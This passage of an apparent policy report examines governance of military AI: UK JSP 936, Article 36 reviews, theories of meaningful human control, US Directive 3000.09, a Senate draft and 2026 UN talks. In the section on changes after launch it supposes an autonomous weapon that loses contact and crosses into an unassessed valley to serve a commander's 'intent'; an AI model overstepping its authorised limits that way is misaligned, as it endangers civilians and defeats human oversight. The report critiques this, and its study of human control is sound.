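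Heijnen and colleagues use an imaginary set of remotely activated guns that protect the gate of a military base to show how a review can affect design. Reviewers examine the guns before anyone uses them, and their findings lead to requirements for the operator's interface and for automatic responses to failures.

Lawyers disagree about software that only advises. On a narrow reading, the ranking tool is not a weapon because it cannot injure anyone and a person decides whether to act on its list. Armies have long used maps, databases and intelligence reports in the same way without treating each as a new weapon. A duty to review all software that might inform an attack could cover weather forecasting tools and spreadsheets, leaving lawyers less time for the systems most likely to cause harm.

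The broader reading relies on the words "means or method of warfare", which the treaty does not define. A force that routinely chooses buildings from a machine's list has arguably adopted a new method of selecting targets, even if it drops the same bombs. Under the narrow reading, a state could also avoid a review by putting the AI in separate advisory software and requiring a quick human approval, although a mistake in the ranking would be just as dangerous.

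The broader reading is more convincing for tools built to nominate or rank targets, because they directly influence which people and buildings a force attacks. It needn't extend to every general-purpose program on a headquarters computer. A government that rejects this reading can still review targeting tools as a matter of policy. In either case, the commander must apply the law to each attack, since a review before deployment cannot establish what will be inside a building at the time of an attack.

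The published part of JSP 936 requires teams to seek legal advice at the start of a project and at later stages where relevant, and to use the analysis of function allocation to support legal reviews. It does not mention Article 36. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that participants recommended including guidance on Article 36 reviews in future AI toolkits and warned that ethical risk assessment should not become a "tick-box exercise".

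### Where the method falls short

In its cover note, the ministry calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Under the note, teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry is honest about this gap, and demanding full compliance at once might have halted useful work. But the note sets no deadline and doesn't require a team to keep a system out of service until it complies.

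Human factors are a particular weakness. For military equipment, teams must follow the process in JSP 912, another ministry publication. According to a footnote, this process, its associated defence standard and its technical guides do not specifically address AI. Ordinary human-factors work can still show whether text is legible or an operator is overloaded. But a team building the ranking tool will have to set its own standard for how often operators should be able to spot a persuasive but wrong recommendation.

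The directive's treatment of explanation is more contentious. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that nobody may be able to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision. It concludes that effectiveness and performance are what matter, and that testing can establish the overall risk. There is a good case for this, since people rely on plenty of technology they don't understand, and a fluent explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive. For a ship's missile defence system, thorough testing may be far more useful than an explanation operators have no time to read.

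Performance figures can help an official decide whether to put the ranking tool into service, but they are much less useful to its operator because they don't show whether a particular building is one of the 90 correct flags or one of the 495 mistakes. The law requires everything feasible to be done to verify the particular target. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on moving civilian research into defence software, notes that without a "justification trail" an operator has nothing to check before acting on a classification. This trail need not explain the inside of a neural network. It could consist of dated images, named sources and the evidence against an attack. The directive says that models should include appropriate explanations and measures of uncertainty, but here too it says "should" rather than "must".

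The usefulness of test results also depends on how closely the test resembles the operation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how confidence in a system rests on claims, evidence and an argument connecting the two. Evidence from one version, place and set of measurements supports a claim about the system in service only as far as those details match its actual use. A score of 90% on last year's images of another city would be evidence about the ranking tool, but the team would still have to explain why that score should hold in the city where they plan to use it.

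Comparisons with people have a similar problem. The directive suggests that a team may be able to justify AI by arguing that it is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. Suppose analysts used to nominate ten buildings a day and were wrong about one. A tool with the same error rate that nominates 100 buildings a day will be wrong about ten, so operators will have ten times as many mistakes to catch.

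These problems get worse when forces need equipment urgently. The ethics panel observed that greater explainability might have to compensate for rushed testing. That is hard to reconcile with a directive that relies on testing because explanation may be impossible, and a hurried project could end up with little testing and little explainability. *The UK's AI Principles* warns that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage" and suggests saving time by reusing assessments from the ministry's library of earlier projects.

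American procurement rules leave some details of AI testing to supplementary guidance. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting AI. It rated the rules' coverage of testing as explicit only when the Pentagon's separate AI guidance was included, because the core testing guidance lacks some of what a strong test plan for AI needs.

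### Progress since publication

The best public evidence of how the directive works in practice is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on its Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen defence organisations, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office, had each nominated one. The officers oversee AI governance and submit annual statements of assurance, but they do not test or certify individual systems, so someone else has to establish whether operators of the ranking tool can spot its mistakes.

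According to the report, the ministry's implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had built the directive into their existing checks. The most significant challenge across all the officers' statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Turning high-level policy into practical guidance for specific uses remained "an ongoing task", and a team needs to do this work before it can write requirements like the three above.

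The ministry also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. The evidence for this is limited because the organisations were reporting on themselves. The ministry did not publish how many systems the organisations had assessed, referred upwards, refused or halted. The summary includes a call to act on the report's recommendations, but the published text does not list them.

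Outside assessments reach similar conclusions. Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including evidence and human-AI interaction. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they approve of the basic framework but see a need for better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities.

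Some of that guidance has started to appear. In *AI and Defence*, Whittaker describes a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre with templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when he wrote. He also calls for system cards that cover the wider system and its risks. Both kinds of card would help a team choose or reuse a ranking tool, but an operator judging a single building would still need the evidence for that building.

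The defence secretary and senior leaders announced a taskforce for rapid AI delivery in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), a letter to staff published in June. The taskforce's priorities include software that processes intelligence quickly to support operational decisions, a description that would fit the ranking tool. The leaders also promise to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI and to explore ways of rapidly evaluating any supplier's model, but they do not mention JSP 936.

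## What makes human control meaningful

Better evidence and more time help an operator judge a building, but the design team still has to decide how much of each is enough. The usual standard is "meaningful human control", which means that a person's influence over a system is informed, timely and effective enough for that person to bear responsibility. The term began as a campaign demand, and philosophers and engineers have since tried to turn it into checkable conditions.

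### Where the term came from

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to the group's report on autonomy in British weapons. Moyes demanded a robust definition of such control "over individual attacks" and wanted it at the centre of efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons (quoted in Wood, 2026). By 2014 the term was a main theme of the UN talks.

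Campaigners feared that a weapon would choose whom to kill and that nobody would be answerable for a mistake. Requiring a human in the loop doesn't solve this, because that person's whole job might be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a description that *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes from two earlier writers. The word "meaningful" is supposed to exclude such cases. The campaign group Article 36 said little about what else the word required, so "meaningful human control" was easy to support but hard to apply. The United States criticised the term as subjective, and negotiators at the UN now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

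### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on when people are responsible for ordinary actions. On their view, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. A man with severe agoraphobia may know that he should go outside to help someone but be unable to do it, so his behaviour fails to respond to a reason he accepts. By contrast, someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to decide at random.

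Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to people and machines, treating them as one system that produces a decision. They set two necessary conditions.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is what the system would have done if the facts had been different. It would have to detect whether children were at the target, and change its behaviour if they were. One correct result is weak evidence that a system can do this. One well-known image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it labelled a wolf.

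Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible. That person does not have to be present at the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding, which is hard to achieve in a large organisation. Suppose the programmers know exactly how a weapon fails but assume that commanders will deal with it, while the commanders accept responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is. The tracing condition then fails, even though nobody has bad intentions and each group has part of the understanding required.

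Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, meets both conditions. The commander is clearly to blame, but this doesn't protect the civilians.

Meaningful control also depends on whose reasons the system tracks, and at what level. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track "proximal" reasons perfectly and still fail to track "distal" ones. For example, a ranking tool might follow an operator's instruction to show all buildings with night-time traffic (the proximal reason) but defeat the commander's purpose of finding enemy positions without endangering residents (the distal reason).

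### Four properties for designers

An engineer can't do much with an instruction to "track moral reasons", so in *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived four properties that a design team can work on. Their examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties also apply to targeting.

1. *A moral operational design domain.* The team defines where the system ought to operate as well as where it can, and keeps it within those limits. A hammer can work as a weapon, but that isn't what it ought to be for. A ranking tool may function perfectly well in a crowded district where its owners have decided that the risk to residents is too high.
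2. *Compatible representations.* People and software need pictures of the task, the situation and each other's limits that fit together. A car becomes dangerous when the driver believes the car is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge.
3. *Ability and authority to match responsibility.* People should answer only for what they have authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. A manager who signs off a hiring program's recommendations without assessing the candidates has the authority but isn't exercising the control.
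4. *Links between human decisions and machine actions.* People who make morally important decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for them. Afterwards, an investigator should be able to work back from any outcome to the decisions behind it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the moral limits in the first property will stay blurred, because people disagree about them and software can't easily measure them. They want humans, not the software, to judge when a case falls outside them. The third property is therefore especially important, because someone must be able to act on that judgment.

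### Limits on the weapon, the environment and the supervision

Boulanin and colleagues gave a more practical account in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They sorted the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon into three kinds.

Users can limit the weapon's types of target, the area and time in which it operates, and the effects it can have. They can add a mechanism that shuts it down. They can control the environment, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out while it is active. They can also assign a supervisor who watches the weapon and can intervene.

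This division is useful in practice because strength in one kind of measure can make up for weakness in another. A ship's missile defences may fire too fast for useful supervision, but they can have a narrow range of targets and operate in open sea. The philosophical conditions are better for judging whether anyone understands the arrangement as a whole and is accountable for it.

### Thirty seconds and a yes/no button

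A hurried version of the ranking tool from the previous section might show the operator a block of flats, a score of 87 and one overhead photograph. The operator has 30 seconds to press yes or no, and a yes sends the building to an aircrew without further review. The software excludes known hospitals and schools and logs every answer. But the operator can't open the reports behind the score, request a new image or postpone the decision. A family moved into the building yesterday, but the tool never used the analyst's report that mentions them.

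| Account | Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two philosophical conditions | Tracking | Fails | The screen would look the same if the family weren't there |
| | Tracing | Fails for the operator | The operator expects to be blamed but doesn't know how the tool goes wrong |
| Four design properties | Moral design domain | Partly met | Hospitals and schools are excluded, but nobody has set a rule for homes |
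| | Compatible representations | Fails | The operator reads 87 as a probability; it measures resemblance to earlier targets |
| | Ability, authority and responsibility | Fails | The operator may refuse any building but can't tell which ones to refuse |
| | Links to human decisions | Partly met | The log shows who pressed yes, but not who chose the 30-second limit |
| SIPRI and Red Cross measures | Limits on the weapon | Partly met | The exclusions rule out some mistakes |
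| | Limits on the environment | Fails | Civilians can move in at any time |
| | Human supervision | Fails in practice | A person can stop the strike but has no basis for doing so |

Extending the short time limit to ten minutes would barely help this operator, because the family would still be missing from the screen. To restore tracking, the team has to give the operator the report or another look, and then enough time to use that information.

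Tracing is more complicated, because a commander who chose the 30-second limit, knew the tool's error rate and accepted responsibility for the results could satisfy the condition even though the operator doesn't. Responsibility would then rest mainly with the commander, but in practice an organisation may prefer to blame the person who pressed yes. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, call this "nominal" human control, where the person is there mostly to satisfy a policy or to act as a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

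The same button would be much less worrying at an isolated military airfield with no civilians nearby. An operator who approved everything would do little harm to civilians there, mostly because of the limits on the environment. The control would come less from the button than from the people who chose the airfield and checked that it was clear.

### Measuring control in a team

Most real cases are less extreme, so a tester needs a way to tell more control from less. Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, report that a NATO team identified six dimensions of control. These are the person's freedom to choose between courses of action, ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. The operator with the button scores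 poorly on nearly all of them, including freedom of choice, because "wait" isn't an option.

Testing the operator alone would still miss much of what makes control meaningful. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen (2023) describes a method he developed with colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The method treats control as a property of the whole team over a longer period, including its people, machines, ways of interacting and surroundings. People exercise some control by making moral decisions before a problem arises, and some in real time. The people to evaluate therefore include those who set the limits as well as the operators who work within them.

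Van Diggelen gives three ways to improve control, and each suggests something different to test.

- Commanders can ban a system from certain places, such as armed ground robots from cities. A tester would check whether the robots stay out and whether commanders keep to the ban under pressure.
- In a "mixed control" team, the machine does the routine work and a person takes over on noticing a moral decision. Here the tester would count how many such decisions the person notices, and whether they take over in time.
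- Software can have just enough moral reasoning to recognise a sensitive case and pass it to a human. The dangerous failures are the cases it doesn't pass on, because nobody gets a warning.

Van Diggelen presents the work as a first step towards detailed standards, and compares the field to the early days of safety research. There is no agreed scale for scoring a team on meaningful control, so a tester has to choose both the measures and the pass mark.

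Paired cases are one way to test tracking directly. In a hypothetical test, a full team of operators and commanders could review 20 buildings in which the available evidence shows no civilians. On another day, they would review 20 closely matched buildings with the same military value, but with one report for each that mentions several families. If the team approves 18 buildings in the first set and 17 in the second, the families have made almost no difference to its decisions. If approvals fall from 18 to 4, the team is responding to the families' presence. The tester could also change something irrelevant, such as the weather in the photographs, which should not affect the decisions.

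This would measure what the team does, which is more informative than asking operators whether they feel in control. It wouldn't establish tracing, so the tester could also interview the people responsible and ask them to explain the tool's main failures and say which decisions they expect to answer for. How well operators detect a machine's mistakes is a separate question, studied in other experiments.

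### The case for control before launch

All this assumes that a person near the moment of attack can contribute something useful. Several writers think meaningful control depends instead on how the attack is planned. In 2015 the legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that an autonomous weapon can be under sufficient control with no operator involved in the attack, provided commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Deveraux's argument for judging commanders by their planning takes a similar approach.

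Wood gives the fullest recent defence of this position. He argues that requiring control over "individual attacks" would be a disguised ban, ruling out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades and perhaps also ordinary munitions that scatter over an area. In his view, human control matters in the "policy loop", where people set the rules a weapon follows, rather than in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

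Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks are still in the field. The commander could also require several sensors to agree before the weapon fires, or load a list of markings that identify vehicles it must not attack. Each restriction removes some possible mistakes before launch. The weapon then acts as what Wood calls a "will-extending" system, because it carries out a decision a person has already made.

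Wood is more worried about decision-support systems, which can be "will-offloading". A person still makes every strike decision, but the decision becomes a formality because they defer to a recommendation the system has already made. Wood doesn't claim that all decision support works this way, and he thinks design and training make a large difference. But he would presumably see less human control in the 30-second button than in a carefully planned launch with no operator watching. The table above gives some support to that view.

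He also rejects the tracking condition. He argues that an owner controls a thermostat even though it doesn't adjust for a visitor whose medical condition requires a warmer room. International law also doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons. The objection is fair against anyone who wants the weapon itself to reason morally, but weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who apply tracking to the people and the machine together and accept that changing the environment can improve it. They give the example of separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. An anti-tank weapon could similarly pass their test if it were confined to an area without bulldozers.

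A bigger problem is that Wood sometimes requires very little control. He says a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it with gross negligence. Elsewhere he says users must know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. The second standard is far more useful, because the first has the same flaw as Deveraux's wide loop and counts reckless use as controlled.

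Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a different argument for early control in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see one. Like the ranking tool's cut-off score, any rule for responding involves a trade-off, here between missing real threats and hitting harmless vans. Santoro thinks senior people should settle this balance in advance, in line with doctrine and law, and build it into the system, rather than leave it to a tired soldier on the spot. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, instead of overriding single decisions.

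He is right that 50 operators shouldn't each set the balance differently. His case against individual overrides depends on the operator having no more information than the system. That is true of the operator with one photograph and a score, but a soldier who can see children climbing into the van knows something that the software may not. Monitoring for patterns also reveals a fault only after several attacks, too late to protect the people in the first van.

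Santoro anticipates the objection that war is too unpredictable for any model. He asks why a stressed human would do better in a situation so new that a well-trained model can't handle it. Often the human wouldn't, but they could recognise that the case is unfamiliar and hold fire, and designers could make software do the same. His argument supports holding fire by default in unfamiliar cases more than it supports letting the system continue.

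Two proposals replace "control" with "command". One, Devitt's (2023) *Meaningful human command*, is modelled on the advance care directives that patients write for a time when they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would likewise write an "advance control directive" that sets out what an autonomous system may do. To prepare, the commander would work through simulations run at a human pace, which would slow down a cyber defence system that reacts in milliseconds and speed up an underwater drone that spends weeks doing almost nothing. Devitt leaves open whether such systems will be predictable enough for the directive to be meaningful.

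In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) rely instead on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that constant supervision sacrifices the speed of autonomous systems and requires a radio link that the enemy can jam, so a machine should be able to act within the commander's intent, as a junior officer does. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but a machine can't trust anyone.

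All these proposals face a practical difficulty. Before launching an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to consider its range and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether anyone can switch it off, how easily an enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Following a procedure doesn't ensure that the commander understands these factors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this list from the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon and use it against Roorda.

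### When the situation changes after launch

Even a commander who understands everything at launch can be wrong an hour later. Wood replies that this is true of all weapons, because circumstances can change while a bullet is in the air. He accepts that precautions must increase with the time and distance between launch and impact, but how much the risk grows also matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any ten-minute period that a civilian vehicle the weapon can't recognise will enter its search area. The risk of at least one such vehicle entering is 2% for a ten-minute mission and, if the periods are independent, about 52% for a six-hour mission. The same knowledge at launch is therefore a much less reliable guide to the longer mission.

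Hepworth and colleagues promote meaningful human command with a story that shows the same difficulty. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, choosing a partly hidden route over a faster, exposed one. The vehicle must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust on the track slows it down, adding 2–3%, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, starts the detour anyway, and is partway round when approval arrives.

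Hepworth and colleagues consider this a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. Waiting in a dead zone could kill the patient, and the commander's main purpose was clear. But they want to extend the approach to all military AI. Suppose the vehicle were a weapon with permission to search one valley, and the enemy tanks had moved into the next valley, where there is a village. A weapon that lost contact and crossed the ridge to serve the commander's "intent" would be attacking a place nobody had assessed. A human subordinate might make the same choice, but could look at the village first and would have to answer for the decision afterwards.

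Boardman and McNeish note that people may have to set controls in advance, rather than supervise live, when an enemy jams communications, when a defence must react faster than a person can, or when there are more machines than people can watch. Planners then have to foresee legal and moral problems and set conditions beforehand for aborting the mission. For a weapon, the safest condition is usually to stop when its permission expires or the situation no longer matches the plan. Some real targets will escape as a result, and for a missile defence system, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing.

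Where an operator has a link to the weapon, planning before launch is a poor reason to give up the chance to intervene. A commander can set the error balance, the area and the time limit in advance, and the operator can still call off the attack if a bus turns into the road.

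## Rules on human judgment in the United States and at the United Nations

Written rules also affect how much a person has to do in an attack. Since 2012, US policy on autonomy in weapons has required that American weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". States have discussed the subject at UN talks in Geneva for more than ten years, and negotiators there have worked on a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither phrase requires a person to approve each attack.

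### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which should attack only targets that an operator has selected. It sets design, testing and training rules for both.

The directive requires designers to give trained operators a screen they can easily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A weapon that lost contact and crossed into a valley nobody had assessed would break this rule. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could intend a six-hour search over a busy road and still comply.

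Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again after software changes. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The department points out that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. That is sensible, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level and leaves officials to develop minimum thresholds.

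The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment and periodically review whether operators and commanders understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions.

Autonomous weapons generally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they must confirm that the weapon's screens, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. A substantial change in the algorithms, missions, surroundings or types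 of target requires a new review, so approval to use a weapon against tanks in a desert wouldn't necessarily cover using it in a city.

Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
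- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

The rules on design, testing and training still apply to all the exempt weapons. The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense because an incoming missile may leave no time for a decision, and destroying it rarely harms anyone. The limit to "equipment" is less reassuring if the term includes aircraft, which usually carry people.

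The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to defend. Senior officials must see evidence that people can exercise judgment over an autonomous weapon, but not over a semi-autonomous one. The exemption rests on the assumption that a weapon is safer when an operator selects every target. Yet automation bias matters most for these weapons, because their main safeguard is the operator's approval.

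The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver doesn't cover the basic rules on design and testing.

### Why "appropriate" does not mean approving each attack

The US Department of Defense does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the rest of its directive shows that the phrase does not always require a person to approve each attack. The directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, and no such weapon could be approved under that requirement.

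The directive also lets people exercise judgment before an attack. Before development, the senior officials must ask whether commanders and operators could exercise judgment in the "planning and employment processes" envisaged for the weapon. For a drone that hunts radars, the important judgments might be which area to search, for what type of radar and for how long. This supports Deveraux's view that planning counts, although the directive doesn't adopt his claim that planning by a trained staff is always enough.

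One practical reason to leave the term open is that a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a crowded town need very different amounts of human involvement. A single rule would either disable the ship's defences or leave the town with too little protection. But an open term also makes it difficult to tell when someone has broken the rule, because outsiders have no standard against which to check officials' decisions about the level appropriate for a particular weapon.

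### Software that only recommends targets

The directive covers some software that only recommends targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly includes weapons that identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or prioritize selected targets, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. If a drone's own software highlights a lorry and waits for approval, the directive's rules on interfaces, testing and training apply.

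The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", and it leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary. The headquarters ranking tool from the earlier example has no weapon attached, so it probably falls outside the directive, even though a mistake in its list could kill as many people as a mistake in the drone's software.

A developer could therefore change which rules apply by moving the same algorithm from a drone to a headquarters. The lawyers who disagree about Article 36 reviews face the same problem. Britain's JSP 936 avoids this problem by covering defence AI whether or not it is part of a weapon.

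### The rewrite and the Senate's draft

In his June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. A new version could change any of the requirements described above, so anyone applying the 2023 text should first check that it is still in force. In July, Just Security argued for updating the definitions without overhauling them. A rewrite could also remove the 2023 requirement that AI in weapons comply with the 2020 list of AI principles, whose standing has been uncertain since Hegseth's January strategy.

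Congress may set rules of its own. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a framework that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. The committee finished the draft on 10 June. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to give it more content:

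- Human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow people to take manual control.
- The people in control must receive adequate monitoring data.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The draft would also write the existing senior review into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Deveraux proposed something similar. Near misses are especially useful because an operator who catches a wrong target reveals a fault before anyone is hurt. The committee would ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not ban its use to choose targets for one.

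According to Liang, the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Writing the review into law would mainly make the safeguards harder to remove. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and Hegseth's monthly board can waive any requirement not set by statute, but neither could set aside a review required by statute unless the statute itself allowed it.

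The tests could be hard to enforce. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that systems work as expected against a realistic enemy, but the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The version the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave the details to the department. In the summer of 2026 Liang judged that the Senate framework faced an uncertain path through Congress. The two chambers must agree on one text and could keep, weaken or drop any of these provisions.

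### The UN draft and its limits

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons, including that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This principle rules out blaming the software for an unlawful strike but doesn't specify which person should be held accountable.

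In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to draw up elements of a possible "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a text that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. A version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how negotiators tried to turn human control into practical steps. (The initials stand for the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

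The draft called context-appropriate human judgement and control "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. It listed five measures that states "should" take:

1. Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
2. Ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
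3. Prevent the weapon from significantly changing the limits of its mission without human intervention.
4. Make sure that the weapon can be switched off in time, or can disable or destroy itself.
5. Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

Read literally, the last measure would exclude enemy soldiers as targets, which is close to what the Red Cross wants, but "should" leaves states free to do otherwise. Most of the list concerns limits that people set before launch, and it permits a weapon that nobody watches if those limits are tight enough. The draft did use "must" for some duties, including having effective internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law.

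Negotiators knew that the timing of human control was unsettled. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations whether the term allowed for indirect human control, exercised before a system selects its target. Human Rights Watch argued in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the draft imposed duties to preserve human control but didn't clearly prohibit systems that inherently lacked it. Negotiators had also removed a passage calling for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A later draft restored those requirements, and in August 2026 the ICRC supported them as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

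### What survived in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the chair presented it to the treaty's parties at a preparatory meeting a week later. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a machine-made transcript of the meeting, in which he describes a requirement for control and human judgment, with related measures. Instead of the August wording on predictability and explanation, he mentions a broader requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", which appears to settle the chair's earlier question in favour of control before launch.

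Several delegations were disappointed. Austria complained that a few states had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the lack of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. France listed several missing subjects, including the review of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, both of which had been in the December draft. The loss of those limits is serious because a commander's assessment before launch is much less useful if the weapon can later change the parameters on which the assessment was based.

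Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but welcomes the text's statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. The US delegation also praised the paragraphs on control and judgment, and said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how to review modified weapons.

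Turkey joined the consensus on the report but interpreted it narrowly. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day of the experts' meeting, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. Turkey also accepted the word "must" only where it reflected a state's existing obligations. The report is not binding, so Turkey could record this position without breaking any rule. States still disagree about whether the agreed wording on human control requires anything new.

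The experts did make progress on which weapons the rules should cover. The chair explained that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system counts if people choose a class of targets and it picks individual objects from that class, but not if it attacks only a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon draws almost the same line, since a model of tank can't count as a "specific target group" under its directive.

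The two approaches differ more over intention. The American exemption from senior review depends partly on whether a weapon has a mode intended for autonomous use. If the developers of the Altius drone intend no such mode, the drone can qualify for the exemption, but it would still fit the UN description because it can carry out a whole mission alone. As a partial safeguard, the Pentagon requires its commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon outside the terms of the exemption.

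### The decision of 21 November

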